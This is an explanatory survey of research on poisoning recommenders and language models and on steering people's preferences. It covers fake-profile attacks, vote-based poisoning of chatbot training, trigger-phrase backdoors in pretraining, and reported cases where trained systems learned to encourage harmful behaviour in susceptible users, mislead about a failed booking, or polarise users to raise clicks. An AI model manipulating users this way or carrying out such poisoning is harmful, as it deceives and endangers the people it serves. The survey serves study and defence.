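An attacker who wants to influence many people at once can create several fake accounts. When the service retrains, it fits each item's vector to the ratings of everyone who rated that item, including the fake accounts. Each fake account gets a user vector based on its ratings. An account that imitates jazz fans will have a vector similar to theirs, so its five-star rating of a new song raises the song's predicted rating for jazz fans more than for other people.

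Li, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering*, cite cruder attacks with fake profiles from 2002 and 2005. They calculated the fake ratings instead of relying on rules of thumb. They derived how the trained vectors respond to a small change in each fake rating, then repeatedly adjusted the ratings in the direction that helped the attacker most. The attacker could aim to make all predictions worse, to promote or demote one item, or to promote an item while disturbing the other predictions as little as possible.

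In tests on MovieLens, the calculated profiles did more damage than random ones. The most damaging profiles rated films chosen uniformly at random, so a simple statistical test could distinguish them from real users. Li and colleagues therefore built a second version that also imitated real rating patterns. It was slightly less effective, but the same test no longer distinguished the fake users from real ones. To study the worst case, the team assumed that the attacker knows all the ratings and the learning algorithm.

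More recent work assumes that the attacker knows less. In *IndirectAD* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the attacker has half of the data but doesn't know which model the service uses. The attacker trains a substitute model and looks for a *trigger item* that is easy to promote to the intended audience. The fake profiles contain both the trigger and the target, which is the item the attacker wants recommended. For example, an attacker who wants crime readers to see a gardening book might promote a crime novel and make it look as though its readers also buy the gardening book. Earlier attacks typically needed fake accounts equal to at least 1% of the user base, while this one used 0.1% or less.

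*Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on a recommender built on a 3-billion-parameter language model, which reads a user's history as text and predicts the next item. The attacker sees 20% of the interactions and can make a limited number of queries, but knows neither the model nor its instructions. They use another language model to guess the instructions, train a smaller substitute for the recommender, and add fake users numbering 2% of the real ones. They also rewrite the titles of the items they want to promote, which requires control over the listings. The targets were five of the least popular items in each data set.

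| Study and data | Fake users | List length | Users shown the target, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mao and colleagues, Amazon books | 10 | 20 | 0% | 1.14% |
| Same, smaller attack | 5 | 20 | 0% | 0.38% |
| Same, Steam games | 15 | 20 | 0% | 0.83% |
| Same, MovieLens 1M | 3 | 20 | 5.36% | 6.51% |
| Zhao and colleagues, Amazon beauty products | about 800 | 10 | 0.0105% | 0.0405% |
| Same, Steam games | about 600 | 50 | 0.084% | 0.164% |
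| Same, Goodreads books | about 120 | 50 | 0% | 0.066% |

The rows for Mao and colleagues come from a matrix-factorisation model and count only the users the attacker targeted. The percentages for Amazon books are all multiples of about 0.095, which is consistent with a test of roughly 1,050 users. If so, 1.14% is about a dozen people, reached with ten fake accounts. The MovieLens gain is hard to interpret because two measurements without any attack gave different results, 5.36% and 5.82%. Mao and colleagues caution that using few accounts does not get an attacker past bot detection, and that repeatedly pairing the trigger with the target could itself reveal the attack.

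The attack on the language-model recommender almost quadrupled the exposure of the beauty products, but their exposure was tiny to begin with. Across all 40,226 users, the increase of 0.03 percentage points would show a target product to about 12 more people, and the attack used about 800 fake accounts. On Goodreads, inserting punctuation into the titles achieved the same 0.066% with no fake users. Hiding the model and its instructions therefore does not fully protect a recommender, but these results don't show that anyone can easily make an unpopular product popular.

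### Planting items for a real user to like

An attacker can also supply the items and let the victim rate them. Xing, He and Li (2026) studied this in *The Like Trap*, using a simulated social-media feed where each user was an AI agent managing a person's account. The attacker knows the account's public profile and publishes all the attack posts at the start, so the attack is static. The posts form a chain of five stages, the first closely matching the profile and each later one matching it less.

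The feed scores a post by its similarity to the user's profile, multiplied by

1 + the average similarity to the last five posts the user liked

Liking posts from one stage raises the scores of posts in the next, and all the likes are the agent's own.

This formula also limits how far the chain can lead. Let σ be a planted post's similarity to the profile, and σ* the similarity of the last ordinary post that would make it into the pool of candidates. If the user has just liked planted posts almost identical to this one, its score is about 2σ. If ordinary posts are scattered evenly around the profile, the competing post scores about σ*(1 + σ*σ). The planted post gets in only if its score is at least as high, which requires

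σ ≥ σ*/(2 − σ*²)

With σ* = 0.8, the minimum is about 0.59. Likes can therefore bring in posts well below the usual threshold, but no chain of likes can bring in a post below that minimum.

In the experiment, the attacker planted 200 posts among 2,000 ordinary ones, and 50 simulated users each went through 400 rounds of ten posts. The final stage first filled half the feed after an average of 179 to 247 rounds, depending on the language model behind the agent. For each user, between 48 and 68 planted posts entered the candidate pool that matched the profile too weakly to get there without likes. The feedback loop worked even for the two of the six models that liked planted posts about as often as ordinary ones.

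The attacker's posts made up 9% of all posts on this small platform, and the same share of a real platform would be a huge number of posts. The simulation also left out the age of posts and other users' reactions, both of which could push planted posts out of the feed. Even when the attacker skipped the chain and published only final-stage posts, 40 of the 50 users saw some of them, though longer chains reached nearly everyone. The experiment measured what the agents saw and liked, not whether a similar feed would change a person's tastes.

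### Strategic users and honest groups

People who try to train their own feeds may also send misleading data. In the three-song example, a listener who wants to hear Z can get it recommended by giving the fourth song five stars, even if they find that song mediocre. Listeners can try a rough version of this without knowing the vectors. For example, a listener might skip a song they enjoy because they don't want a week of similar ones. The service would then underestimate how much they like the song, although the skip correctly reflects what they want to hear next.

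A real listener who gives false ratings gets worse recommendations. After the five-star rating, the service predicts that the listener would give the mediocre song 4.4 stars, up from 2, and will recommend others like it. A fake account has no listener, so an attacker can send extreme ratings without having to listen to the recommended songs.

Real users can also coordinate, as when fans agree to promote a musician. If ten members of a reading group all recorded the same two books, they would create the same kind of link as Mao and colleagues' fake profiles. If the group's profiles matched the fake ones exactly, they would have the same effect, because the recommender's training depends only on the data. In practice the group would probably have less effect, because the attacker uses a substitute model to choose the rest of each profile.

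How far a group can move an estimate depends on whether its members had already rated the item. Suppose a song's average rating is 3 stars, and 5% of the ratings come from fans who sincerely gave it 4. If they all change their ratings to 5, the average rises by 0.05. If an attacker instead adds fake five-star ratings until they make up 5% of the total, the average rises by 0.10. The fans have less effect because their sincere ratings were already in the average. The average would also rise by 0.10 if those new five-star ratings were sincere and came from fans who had never rated the song.

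Fans who organise to rate a song highly tell the service something true about what some of its users like, and the average was arguably less accurate before they rated it. The new average may still be misleading if people who dislike the song haven't organised in the same way. A defence that discards sudden bursts of similar ratings would remove the fans' ratings along with the attacker's, and users would lose some of their influence. Looking for fake accounts would keep the fans' ratings but miss a record label that pays real listeners for five-star ratings.

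## Can people's own preferences and opinions be steered in the same way?

Besides sending fake picks, an adversary can try to change what the listener likes. The songs a service plays may also change the listener's tastes without anyone intending it.

### A loop with two states

Let p be the listener's actual preference for A over B, on the same scale as the service's estimate θ, so that the listener picks A with probability σ(p). Suppose each A song the listener hears moves p 2% of the way towards 3, and each B song moves it 2% of the way towards −3. There are now two update rules:

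p ← p + 0.02(s − p)

θ ← θ + η(y − σ(θ))

Here s is 3 after an A song and −3 after a B song, and y again records the listener's pick. The listener's picks depend on p and change θ. The service uses θ to decide what to play, and what it plays changes p.

Suppose the listener starts indifferent, and a few chance picks make θ slightly positive. If the service then plays only A songs, p reaches 2.6 after 100 of them. The listener now picks A 93% of the time, and those picks raise θ further. Another indifferent listener, whose first picks happened to be B, could end up with the opposite taste. If the service had played A and B songs at random, p would typically have stayed within about 0.3 of zero.

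Someone who controls only what the listener hears can change both numbers but cannot keep them different for long, because θ follows the listener's honest picks. An adversary still needs false picks to make the service wrong about the listener.

At the start, even a service that knows p exactly mispredicts half of the listener's picks. Once p is 2.6, it mispredicts only 7%. The predictions improved because the listener became more predictable, so a low prediction error can't show whether the service discovered a taste or created one. The record of picks can't show this either, because a listener who came to love A through a friend would leave the same record of a gradual shift towards A. To find out, the service would have to compare this listener with similar people who heard something else, such as songs chosen at random.

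### Which choices a recommender can bring about

In *Diversified Recommendations for Agents with Adaptive Preferences*, Agarwal and Brown (2022) asked which patterns of choice a recommender can produce when a person's tastes depend on their past choices. In their model, the recommender repeatedly shows a menu of k items out of n. The person picks one with probability proportional to its score, and the scores depend on each item's share of the person's past choices.

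Suppose a recommender offers a listener two of three songs at a time. Song A always has a score of 1 and song B a score of 0.5. Song C's score is 0.25 plus 0.75 times its share of the listener's past choices. A listener with a long history and no picks of C will choose it a third of the time when offered B and C, and less often when offered A and C. At first, then, the recommender can't get the listener to choose C more than a third of the time. But if it keeps offering B and C, each pick of C raises C's score. C's share of the history climbs towards 58%, where it levels off because the chance that the listener picks C again equals that share. Changing tastes let the recommender reach more patterns of choice, but it still can't get this listener to choose C nearly all the time.

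Agarwal and Brown therefore distinguish the patterns of choice that menus can produce now from those that menus can produce whatever the person has chosen before. They prove that menus can produce patterns close to an even spread over all items, regardless of past choices, if every item's score always stays above k²/n, on a scale with a maximum of 1. For menus of k = 5 items from a catalogue of n = 1,000, this threshold is 0.025. With a higher minimum score, the recommender can also come close to any sufficiently varied pattern. Patterns concentrated on a few items have no such guarantee.

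Even a recommender that knows exactly how a person's tastes respond to its menus can't always do as well as the best fixed mixture of menus. It learns what each choice is worth to it only as it goes along, and by then its early menus may have changed the person's tastes irreversibly.

Learning how tastes respond can also take a very long time. To find out how someone behaves when half of their history is jazz, the recommender first has to make half of their history jazz. If they have never chosen jazz, that doubles the history's length. Doing the same for 30 genres in turn would multiply the length by about a billion. Agarwal and Brown avoid this by studying only preference rules that a recommender can work out from behaviour near an even spread. These include polynomials of limited degree but not common kinds of neural network. These results are theorems about a model of a person, and nobody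 knows whether real tastes follow a rule of this kind.

### Estimating and penalising induced shifts

An *induced preference shift* is a change that a recommender causes in what people want. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) proposed estimating such shifts before a company deploys a new recommender. They train a neural network on records of what people saw and chose, so that it learns how preferences change in response to recommendations. They then use the network to simulate how the same people's preferences would change under a different recommender. They have to assume how preferences lead to choices, because nobody can observe preferences directly.

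To judge a shift, the team asks how much a person would have valued the items they chose if they still had their initial preferences, or if they had the preferences they would have developed under random recommendations. The paper calls changes under random recommendations *natural* shifts. A recommender that scores well on people's current preferences but badly on both of these comparisons has probably changed their preferences to suit its content.

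The team tested this entirely on simulated users. They represented each user's preferences as a direction on a circle, and made users choose less randomly in some parts of the circle than in others. A recommender could therefore earn more engagement by shifting users' preferences to the parts where their choices were more predictable. The team compared *myopic* recommenders, which consider only the next choice, with ones that use reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over a longer period. They also rewarded the penalised versions for items that users would have valued under the two comparison preferences.

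| Value of the chosen items, judged by | Myopic | Long-term | Myopic, penalised | Long-term, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Preferences under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

The unpenalised long-term recommender achieved the highest engagement by giving people things that, on average, they would originally have considered worthless. The myopic recommender shifted people's preferences in the same direction but less far, so looking only one step ahead reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Penalising the long-term recommender prevented the most extreme shifts but cut engagement by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but a company might find it hard to accept.

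These scores were based on the simulated users' true preferences, which a real company would not know. When the team used its learned model of users to both train and judge the recommenders, the unpenalised long-term recommender appeared to score 7.17 in total, when its true score was 3.36. It still ranked below the penalised one, but looked far less harmful than it was. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting in which a recommender benefits from steering users, and that real people's preferences probably change in more complicated ways.

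### User tampering

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) uses a causal diagram to trace a recommender's incentive to change users' opinions. A recommendation affects the user's opinions, the opinions affect later clicks, and the clicks determine the recommender's reward. User tampering is *learnable* if changing opinions along this path can raise the expected reward. A recommender *exploits* it if, in at least one situation, its trained policy makes a different recommendation than it would have learned to make if recommendations did not affect opinions.

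Their simulation had five users, from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing, and three news sources. Each user received 30 recommendations. The designers assumed that left- or right-wing users who see an article from the opposing side become more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a maximum of 75%. They based this assumption loosely on research into polarisation on social media.

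The recommender learned a plan with three stages. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session testing their reactions to left-wing and centrist articles. It then recommended mostly right-wing articles, which these users seldom clicked on but which made them more partisan. In the second half, it recommended mostly left-wing articles, which they did click on. It followed the same plan with right-wing users, but with left and right swapped, and it recommended articles to the centrist user that matched their existing preferences. The same stages appeared with users it had not been trained on.

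Tampering brought little benefit even here. A much simpler recommender, which chose at random for ten articles and then stuck with whichever source had done best, earned similar rewards. A rough calculation shows why. The strongly left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article, so showing 30 of them would earn 12 clicks on average. If the three-stage plan raised that chance to 75% by the halfway point, it would earn about 14 clicks. But the learning algorithm settled on tampering in repeated training runs, so a small gain can be enough to lead a reward-maximising system to tamper.

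### Language models and susceptible users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, found a similar result with chatbots. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained language model, on repeated rounds of thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. Llama-3-8B-Instruct also simulated the users, though in one scenario a different model, GPT-4o-mini, supplied the ratings.

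In one scenario, simulated users asked a therapy chatbot about urges such as using drugs or stealing. Most rewarded sound advice, but a minority rewarded encouragement, and their background descriptions hinted at which kind of user they were. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage the harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

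A 2% minority can have this much influence because the chatbot can respond differently to different people. As with votes on a contested pair of songs, influence depends on the share of feedback in the relevant cases, and nearly all the feedback from conversations with susceptible users rewarded encouragement. Averages across all users also hide the problem. The chatbot trained with 2% susceptible users scored the same on standard tests for flattery and toxic language as it did before training.

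Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing in ordinary safety training data improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training data. Using a second model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data often helped. But in a scenario where the chatbot's booking tool failed, the chatbot learned to talk people out of booking, instead of claiming that the booking had succeeded as it did without the filter. The new behaviour is harder to recognise as a problem.

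In the therapy scenario, the chatbot mostly exploits a wish the user already has. Another scenario comes closer to changing what people want. Simulated users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and later gave higher ratings if they tried it and enjoyed it. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, and more users tried it. Williams and colleagues describe this set-up as unrealistic, and none of their experiments involved real users. The flattering version of GPT-4o is the closest real case, although OpenAI only suspects that users' ratings contributed to the flattery.

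### An adversary trained on a model of human choice

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) tested an adversary on real people. They had no formula for how people learn, so they fitted a small neural network to records of people doing a task. The network predicts a person's next choice and updates its internal state after every trial. They used reinforcement learning to train an adversary against this network, then tested the adversary on new volunteers.

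In the first task, people repeatedly chose between two squares and sometimes earned a reward of one cent. The adversary tried to make them prefer one square. Before each choice, it decided which squares would pay out, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the whole task. It used the fitted network to keep estimating the volunteer's state from their choices. It tended to place rewards on the target square when the person was likely to choose it, and to use up the other square's rewards when the person was unlikely to notice them. The 157 volunteers chose the target 70% of the time, compared with the 50% that equal rewards might suggest. The fitted network, of which the adversary had an exact model, chose it 76% of the time.

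The adversary needed a good model of its victim. An adversary trained against a standard learning algorithm moved the simulated humans to only 58%, and the one trained on human data moved the standard algorithm to only 55%.

In the second task, people had to press a key for common symbols and hold back for rare ones. The adversary could change only the order of the symbols and did not see how people responded. The 139 volunteers who faced it made an average of 11.7 errors in 350 trials, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. In the third task, people could invest money with a partner who decided how much to return. An adversary trained to maximise its own earnings returned generous amounts at first, then kept more once people trusted it. It earned significantly more from its 209 volunteers than a partner who acted at random. The method also worked for a helpful aim, as another adversary,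 trained to make the earnings equal, reduced the gap between itself and its 155 volunteers.

These experiments show that an adversary can fit a model of human choice, use it to plan, and move real people in the planned direction. But the adversary controlled nearly everything relevant that people saw, the stakes were tiny, and each task offered only a few actions. Dezfouli and colleagues also did not compare adaptive and non-adaptive adversaries on the same task with people, so the results don't show how much it helped the adversary to respond to the volunteers' choices.

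### Persuasion in conversation

Political opinions are harder to move than choices between two squares, because people bring knowledge and commitments to them. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. In the opinion experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after talking. The AI systems raised agreement by about 13 points compared with a chat about something else. Champion debaters, who chose the topics and had paid time to prepare, raised it by 8.3 points, professional canvassers by 6.9 and members of the public by 4.7.

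The AI's advantage came mainly from how much it could write. When limited to the length and speed of human messages, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The limit cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12 and reduced the AI's persuasive effect by 4.2 points. If the drop in claims explained the whole reduction and each doubling of claims had the same effect, a doubling would add about 2.6 points, so a persuader would soon see diminishing returns from adding more claims.

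AI persuasion also changed what people did. In a separate experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking to a professional fundraiser.

Most of the change in opinion did not last. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. To make the change last, a persuader would probably have to keep returning to the subject, much as an attacker must keep sending fake picks while honest ones arrive.

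People in these studies had agreed to a conversation, which typically lasted 14 minutes. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested something closer to everyday use by giving 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot secretly argued against the person's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. This moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation, and their opinions moved by the equivalent of 21 points.

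The stealth chatbot could argue only when people raised the subject, while the open conversation was devoted to it, so the result doesn't show that an argument loses force when its purpose is hidden. The experiment does show that a persuader's skill in argument matters little if people seldom have the argument. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone into a persuasive conversation.

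### How far the control analogy holds

The music service's arithmetic lets us prove what an attacker can't do, but there is no comparable rule for a person's opinions. Experiments can show that some shifts in opinion are possible (an inner bound), but they can't rule out larger ones (an outer bound). The 1-point result therefore doesn't prove that covert persuasion is always weak, and shifts larger than 13 points may be possible.

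Knowing the individual also seems to help a persuader less than it helps an attacker who poisons data. Argyle (2025) found that neither tailoring messages to the person nor letting people interact with the AI persuaded them much more than a single generic message. The adversary in the two-square task used each observation to decide where to place the next reward, whereas a persuader who learns someone's age or political party still has to guess which argument will work.

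The direction of the change may also matter. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, conversations with an AI reduced people's confidence in their views for up to 21 days, but attempts to increase it had no detectable effect. The Bradley–Terry score also falls to zero faster than it builds up on the other side, although nothing suggests the cause is the same. People without a firm view may be movable in either direction. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the AI could substantially raise or lower their belief in it.

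Unlike the service's score, people can react to an attempt to steer them. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), some participants first saw a card that disclosed the chatbot's persuasive purpose and its exact instructions. The chatbot's estimated effect on them was at least 2 points lower on each of the 60 policy issues. A simple label made little difference, so people seem to resist when they know what the chatbot is trying to do. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a general warning before the conversation also gives some protection.

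Other people and events keep influencing opinions too. In the experiments by Costello and colleagues, a later correction reversed the increase in conspiracy belief. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that if campaigns and intelligence agencies could turn the laboratory results into real influence, we should expect to see it by now, and finds no evidence of it. This is a reason to doubt that the effects are large, but a successful covert campaign would be hard to detect.

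The analogy therefore fits best for recommenders and simple repeated choices, where one party controls most of what a person sees and can measure each response. For political opinions, effects depend on the number of messages and fade when the messages stop, as the analogy implies, but we can't yet use it to predict how far a given person will move.

### Manipulation and legitimate changes of mind

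A listener might come to prefer B because a friend explained what to listen for, or because the service stopped playing A. The value of p could be the same in both cases, so they must differ in how the change happened.

Comparing people's preferences with those they would have had under random recommendations does not capture that difference. A good music teacher also produces tastes that random listening would not, so a recommender penalised for such shifts would avoid teaching. Carroll and colleagues accept this drawback and treat a large shift as a reason to investigate, not as proof of harm. The definition of exploited tampering has the same difficulty. A service that plays simple jazz first so that listeners can enjoy more demanding jazz later is choosing songs for their effect on taste, so it would meet the definition. Kasirzadeh and Evans themselves note that designers still need a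 better way to separate natural changes from induced ones.

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion from manipulation by process. Persuasion gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, while manipulation bypasses that scrutiny by deceiving them. On this view, the teacher is persuading and the chatbot that lies about a booking is manipulating. Many real conversations are harder to classify. Someone who receives 37 claims in 15 minutes could check them in principle, but few people would. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether people felt their partner had made things up, and that false claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

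Honesty is easier to check than the quality of someone's reasoning. When Costello and colleagues instructed the AI to use only accurate information, it became much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories. But a speaker can still mislead people by choosing which accurate facts to present. Requiring honesty also leaves open whether people should be told that someone is trying to change their minds. The stealth chatbot would have hidden its purpose from users even if all its arguments had been true.

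## How far can user feedback shift what a language model has learned to prefer?

The chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained on thumbs-up ratings learned to manipulate some of its users. Users can also try to manipulate a chatbot with their ratings, but they have less control than most of the attackers described so far because they can only vote on answers the chatbot writes.

### From a vote to a new version

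When a user types a prompt, the model *samples* an answer. It picks each word partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. The user may then give the answer a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. The company stores the prompt, the answer and the vote, selects some of these records, and trains the model to give more answers like the ones people upvoted. If the new version passes the company's tests, it replaces the old one for everyone.

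*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes this process for Meta's AI assistant. Users could mark an answer with a heart, called a Love reaction, and about 0.1% of answers received one. Meta assembled a million answers, 10% of them with hearts, and trained a reward model to predict which answers would get a heart. It then used that model, alongside two others for helpfulness and safety, to train a 70-billion-parameter chatbot. Raising the proportion of hearts from 0.1% to 10% gave each answer with a heart about 110 times the weight of an answer without one. Scarce votes therefore help an attacker, because most honest users never vote and the company gives extra weight to the votes it does receive.

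| Step | What an ordinary user controls | What the company controls |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The wording, and how often to send it | Limits on accounts and use |
| Answer | Nothing directly, though the prompt influences it | The model that writes it |
| Vote | Up, down or none | Which kinds of vote it collects |
| Training | Nothing | Which records it uses, and what else it rewards |
| Release | Nothing | The tests, and the decision to release |

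### An attack that uses only prompts and votes

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, tested how much an attacker can do with a user's access to the model. The attacker wants the model to give a false answer to a question that other people may ask. They word their requests so that the model sometimes produces the false statement and sometimes a true one, and they upvote only the false one. The attacker needs this mix because they can't upvote a statement the model never produces, and training could do little to make the false statement more likely if the model always produced it.

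Large models also respond to such requests. GPT-5 produced the attacker's statement in 43% of trials, so collecting 100 false answers to upvote would take about 230 attempts. Hillel and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, rather than GPT-5, and checked the results on another model of similar size. They simulated the record of votes instead of sending votes to a real service.

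Their main training method was KTO (Kahneman–Tversky Optimization), which learns from single upvotes and downvotes. For each answer, KTO calculates

r = log(probability under the new model / probability under the original model)

The loss for an upvoted answer is

1 − σ(β(r − z))

where z measures how far the new model has drifted from the original overall, and β is a setting. Training reduces the loss by raising r, which makes the answer more likely. For a downvoted answer the sign inside σ is reversed, so training makes the answer less likely. The curve σ is steepest where r = z, which is where training starts. Once β(r − z) reaches 2, an upvote pushes r with only 42% of its initial strength.

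In the standard test, the attacker supplied 200 of the 2,000 training examples, and the rest came from a public collection of ordinary feedback. The team measured how often the trained model gave the attacker's answer when choosing between two statements or when writing freely.

| Attacker's target | Training method | Attacker's examples | Test | Attacker's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | KTO | 200 of 2,000 | Two choices | 51% or 65% |
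| False financial news | KTO | 200 of 2,000 | Two choices | 80.7% |
| False financial news | KTO | 100, plus 10,000 clean | Two choices | 73% |
| Insecure code | KTO | 200 of 2,000 | Two choices | 53% |
| Insecure code | KTO | 200 of 2,000 | Free writing | 60% |
| Invented fact or false news | KTO | Up to 2,000 of 5,000 | Free writing | Model kept its original answers |
| False statements, preliminary test | KTO | 5,000 of 10,000 | Free writing | 16% |
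| Invented fact | DPO | 200 of 2,000 | Two choices | 11% |
| Invented fact | DPO | 200 of 2,000 | Free writing | 5% |

Before the attack, the model chose the invented fact 5% of the time. The simpler attack raised this to 51%, and adding the target question to each request raised it to 65%. Random guessing between two statements would give 50%, so the simpler attack removed the model's preference for the truth without clearly replacing it with a preference for the invented fact. For the false news, the rate started at 34%, which Hillel and colleagues attribute to small models' tendency to make things up when asked ambiguous financial questions. The attack with 100 examples raised that rate by 39 percentage points.

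The attacks hardly changed the model's score on a short test of general knowledge, so a company that relied on such a test would have no reason to suspect a problem.

### Why free answers are harder to change

The attack on the invented fact was much weaker when the model wrote freely. To check whether KTO was the obstacle, Hillel and colleagues also tested an attacker who could write the training examples directly. With 200 such examples, the model gave the false answer in 97% of two-choice questions and 93% of free answers, so KTO can teach a false fact from a few hundred examples. The ordinary user's attack was weaker because the votes rewarded a statement the model made in response to a contrived request, and the model seldom repeated it when someone simply asked the question.

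Insecure code transferred better. The attacker wanted programs that connect to a website without checking its security certificate, and the model wrote them in 60% of free coding tasks. The model could already write code this way, so the votes only had to make it do so more often. Hillel and colleagues suggest that a new concept is harder to introduce when it has to override something the model has already learned.

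The results were also weak under DPO, which learns from pairs of answers. The 11% reported is far below 51% or 65%, although Hillel and colleagues call the DPO results comparable to the KTO results. The paper doesn't make clear whether 11% is the final rate or the increase, but the effect is small either way.

DPO's loss suggests one reason. For a preferred answer and a rejected one, it is

−log σ(β(r_preferred − r_rejected))

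The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, so training can reduce it without making the preferred answer common. Suppose a model gives the true answer 90% of the time and the false one 0.1%. Training might cut the true answer to 0.5% and raise the false one to 1%, with other answers making up the rest. The model is now twice as likely to give the false answer as the true one, and would choose it in a two-choice test, but it still gives the false answer only 1% of the time.

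*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes an attack in which the attacker supplied 10% of the preference pairs to make the model express a negative view of AI whenever the subject came up. DPO taught the models to rate the attacker's answers above the rejected ones, but on new prompts the attack succeeded only 30% of the time for Pythia and 7% for Qwen.

Other attacks on DPO do change free-form answers, so the weak results above don't show that DPO is safe in general. In *DPOison-VL* (2026), the attacker supplied 8% of the training pairs for a 2-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images. The attack was already strong on two of the three tasks after two passes through the data. It remained effective on all three after five, so training for longer on the same mixture did not remove its effect.

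### The number of poisoned examples and their share

In the false-news test, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. Hillel and colleagues suggest this is because every poisoned example pushes the model in the same direction, while most ordinary feedback is about other subjects and does not counteract them. The attacker supplies nearly all the relevant data, even if it is a small share of the total, as with votes on a contested pair of songs.

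Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found a similar pattern at a much larger scale in *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. They planted documents in which a trigger phrase was followed by gibberish, so that the model would produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared. Attacks with 100 planted documents failed, but 250 were enough for models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

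The number of poisoned examples also mattered most during *fine-tuning*, the later training that turns such a model into an assistant. Souly and colleagues taught an 8-billion-parameter model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples they needed barely changed when they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

These attackers wrote the poisoned text themselves and used a trigger that honest data would almost never contain. Voters can do neither, so we cannot infer from the figure of 250 documents how many votes an attacker needs. Further training on clean text slowly weakened another behaviour the team had tied to a trigger, a switch from English to German. The team did not test whether behaviours planted in pretraining survive the safety training that companies normally apply afterwards.

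The share matters more when clean data do push back. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) measures how poisoned text damages a model's predictions of ordinary clean text. The damage grows approximately as

Cε^a

where ε is the poisoned share, and C and a are constants fitted to the measurements. The exponent a varies with the size of the model and how long it has trained. Similarly, the proofs for preference data described earlier require the attacker's comparisons to grow in proportion to the data set, because that attacker has to override honest comparisons to impose a whole policy.

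Even when an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, only the examples that enter training count. If a company trained on one in every hundred votes it collected, an attacker who needed 100 examples would have to cast about 10,000 votes. As a service grows, it may train on a smaller fraction of its votes, and the attacker would then have to cast more votes to get the same number of examples into training. An attacker might reduce this loss by learning which records the company prefers to keep.

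### Do larger models resist better?

Hillel and colleagues trained only models with about 7 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial systems. The results of Souly and colleagues give no sign that size alone protects a model, at least against hidden triggers in models of up to 13 billion parameters.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) suggests the opposite for an attack closer to preference learning. The attacker added comments to public discussions in the training text to make models favour one of two named entities. Poisoning 0.1% of the training text raised the smallest model's preference for the favoured entity from 55.3% to 73.9%. After instruction fine-tuning, the preference was 63.9%, compared with 56.5% for a clean model given the same fine-tuning. This model, with 65 million parameters, therefore kept about 40% of the effect,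 while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%.

This protection came from the later training, and the larger models benefited more from it. User votes usually enter near the end of training, so there may be no comparable later stage to weaken their effect before release. These experiments do not show how a model with hundreds of billions of parameters would respond to a few hundred malicious votes.

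### Flipped labels in reward-model training

Companies also pay annotators to compare answers, and train reward models on the results. Wu and colleagues studied attackers who flip some of these comparisons. In their language-model test, the data contained 30,000 pairs of answers, and flipping 0.3% of the labels, or about 90, was enough for near-certain success. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the same few prompts and answers appearing many times in the data, which let the attacker find many comparisons that closely resembled the target.

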